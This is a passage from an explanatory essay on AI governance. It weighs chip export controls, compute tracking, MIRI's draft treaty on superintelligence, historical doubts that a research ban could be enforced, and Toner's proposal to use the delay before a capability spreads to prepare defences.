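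Nobody knows how well the rule would have worked, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding it, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. In July the administration's AI Action Plan went further and encouraged open-weight models, while leaving developers to decide whether to release them. The European Union has been more cautious. Since August 2025 its AI Act has exempted developers of open models from some duties, unless a model is powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk.

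### Controlling chips instead

Many people who want to limit who can build advanced AI prefer to control compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reasons. Large data centres are easy to detect. Sellers can withhold chips, which is not possible with ideas that have already spread. Chips can also be counted, and very few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, and Nvidia's designs account for more than 60% of the world's AI compute.

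The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. There is some evidence that this has hindered Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the embargo on chips was. But DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules at the time, and other buyers have evaded the restrictions. A 2025 study from CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Political support for the restrictions has also fluctuated. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful chip than those China had been allowed to buy, to approved customers there.

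*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a more complete system and calls it nonproliferation, after the policy on nuclear weapons. The system is meant to keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track each advanced chip roughly as they track enriched uranium, licensing sales and carrying out inspections to check that chips are where their owners say. Chips could also be built to confirm their location or switch off if someone moves them without permission. Companies would have to protect their models' weights and build in safeguards against misuse.

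Hendrycks and his co-authors make little attempt to keep research ideas secret. Researchers talk at parties and change jobs, and strict security clearances would drive away many of the foreign scientists American companies depend on. In effect, they accept that knowledge spreads widely (premise 3) and try to prevent rogue actors from turning it into working systems (premise 4).

Their plan would work best against an actor who needs a great many chips. The world had 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the total had been growing 3.3-fold a year. A thousand similar chips, enough to repeat DeepSeek V3's training in under four months, are about one in 17,000 of that stock. A tracking system would have to be extremely accurate to detect their loss. It also wouldn't affect open-weight models that are already on people's computers.

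### Why falling costs weaken the control

Limiting chips is a way to limit capability, but the capability that a given number of chips can produce keeps rising. Suppose the cost of reaching a given capability falls a hundredfold about every three years. A regulator who today watches the handful of companies and states able to spend $100 million would, within six or seven years, have to watch everyone with $10,000, including a good part of the population of a rich country.

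Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, observes in issue 409 of his newsletter *Import AI* that much AI policy assumes only a few organisations can gather enough compute in one place to train a powerful system. Spreading training over many sites challenges that assumption. Clark was following INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights that 18 contributors in America, Australia and northern Europe were training in April 2025. He predicted a run with 70 to 100 billion weights by that December, when Covenant AI was training a model with 72 billion. Such runs are still tiny by frontier standards, so for now they complicate rules about small systems more than rules about the frontier.

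### A treaty that would restrict research too

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) takes falling costs into account in a draft treaty from November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about three times the compute used to train GPT-3, and monitors those above 10^22. Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a registered facility that inspectors can check.

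Sixteen H100s running at 40% of full speed for a year can do

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

An unregistered cluster could do one five-hundredth of the computation in a 10^26 FLOP training run. If better methods cut the compute needed for a fixed result 2.8-fold a year, the cluster could match a 10^26 FLOP model after six years. At 16-fold a year, the lower end of MIRI's own estimate of recent progress, it could do so in just over two. The gap might close more slowly if, as Gundlach and colleagues suspect, many improvements help mainly at large scale, but a limit on chips alone would still eventually stop being effective.

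The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban research on more efficient training, on training across scattered sites, and on methods suited to consumer hardware. Inspectors would interview researchers, governments would protect whistleblowers, and intelligence agencies would look for secret projects. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement could prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it now, but they admit that the political will does not exist and that progress in AI could make the agreement less effective.

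The ban on research matters most if Byrnes is right about a brain-like method. He estimates that training with such a method would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in five weeks. The only way to prevent that would be to stop anyone from finding the method or from publishing it. The history of cryptography suggests this would be hard. The NSA had strong reasons to watch for important research, but it failed to recognise the proposal that led to RSA. Inspectors reading AI papers would have to spot the important ones among many thousands.

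Such a ban would also severely restrict ordinary science. A graduate student who makes a small model train faster on a laptop would be doing restricted work, even if the model were meant to diagnose crop diseases. Supporters can reply that this restriction is acceptable if the alternative is extinction, but that will persuade only people who already consider extinction likely.

### The older doubt that anyone could enforce a ban

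In *Accelerating AI*, the law professor John McGinnis (2010) argued that a ban on AI research would be futile. He pointed out that governments had struggled to verify even limits on nuclear weapons, which need large facilities and can be built in relatively few ways. There are many possible routes to human-level AI, and in his words the research "can be done in a garage". He also dismissed Joy's suggestion that scientists swear an oath not to work on dangerous AI, arguing that many would not share Joy's fears, that governments would want the military benefits, and that even willing scientists could not tell in advance which discoveries would matter.

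He concluded that a ban in democratic countries would give the lead to the worst governments. He preferred public grants for AI designed to be safe. The grants would start small, and panels of scientists would choose the projects.

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had similar doubts. In a 2016 interview with Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he said that even if he ruled the world, he could not see how any reasonable law would delay AI for very long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous". His best idea was a project on an island where researchers could work together without publishing, with pay to match the top hedge funds. He saw roughly no hope of this happening.

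Less than ten years later his institute was drafting a treaty. The cost of the leading systems had changed in between, and neither man had been writing about a technology that needed a hundred thousand specialised chips in one place. *Regulation and AI Risk* mentions the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, who argued in 2015 that AI might be open to regulation after all, because large companies and governments were doing more and more of the work. So far Scherer has been right about the frontier. McGinnis is right about earlier levels such as GPT-2's, which a person can now reach in a garage. The disagreement over human-level AI depends on how much compute it will take. If it takes very little, the old arguments against a ban regain much of their force.

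### Using the delay to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that as costs fall and the hardware needed to produce a capability shrinks from a data centre to an ordinary computer, keeping that capability scarce would require increasingly intrusive surveillance. She would rather accept that it will spread and use the "adaptation buffer", the period between its first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, to adapt.

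How to use this time depends on the danger. If a leading developer finds that its model can plan a cyberattack, companies can use the same model to find and fix their own security flaws. If the danger is a pathogen, governments can stockpile protective equipment, watch for outbreaks and require DNA suppliers to screen orders. None of these measures requires stopping the spread of knowledge. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts such measures by whether they avoid a harmful use, defend against it or repair the damage afterwards.

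This approach may buy too little time. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, defenders had about five months before a comparable open-weight model appeared. That is long enough to repair many known software flaws, but far too short to develop, approve and distribute a vaccine, and perhaps too short even to pass a law on DNA screening. A government that wanted two years to prepare for biological threats would have to act on a forecast, starting at least a year and a half before frontier models reached the dangerous capability.

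Restrictions can therefore still be useful under Toner's approach. Chip controls, security and delayed releases can each add months, and a few extra months are much more useful when someone has a plan for them. Giving defenders access to a model before its general release already combines a delay with a plan for using it. Unlike a permanent ban, this approach can be worthwhile even if every restriction eventually fails.

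This approach depends on somebody noticing the capability early and telling the people who need to prepare. As companies publish less and keep stronger models for internal use, outsiders may learn of a danger only when a product comes out, leaving them less time to prepare. The approach is also designed to address misuse, where the first system serves as a warning about later ones. It offers little protection if, as Byrnes fears, the first superintelligence causes a catastrophe.
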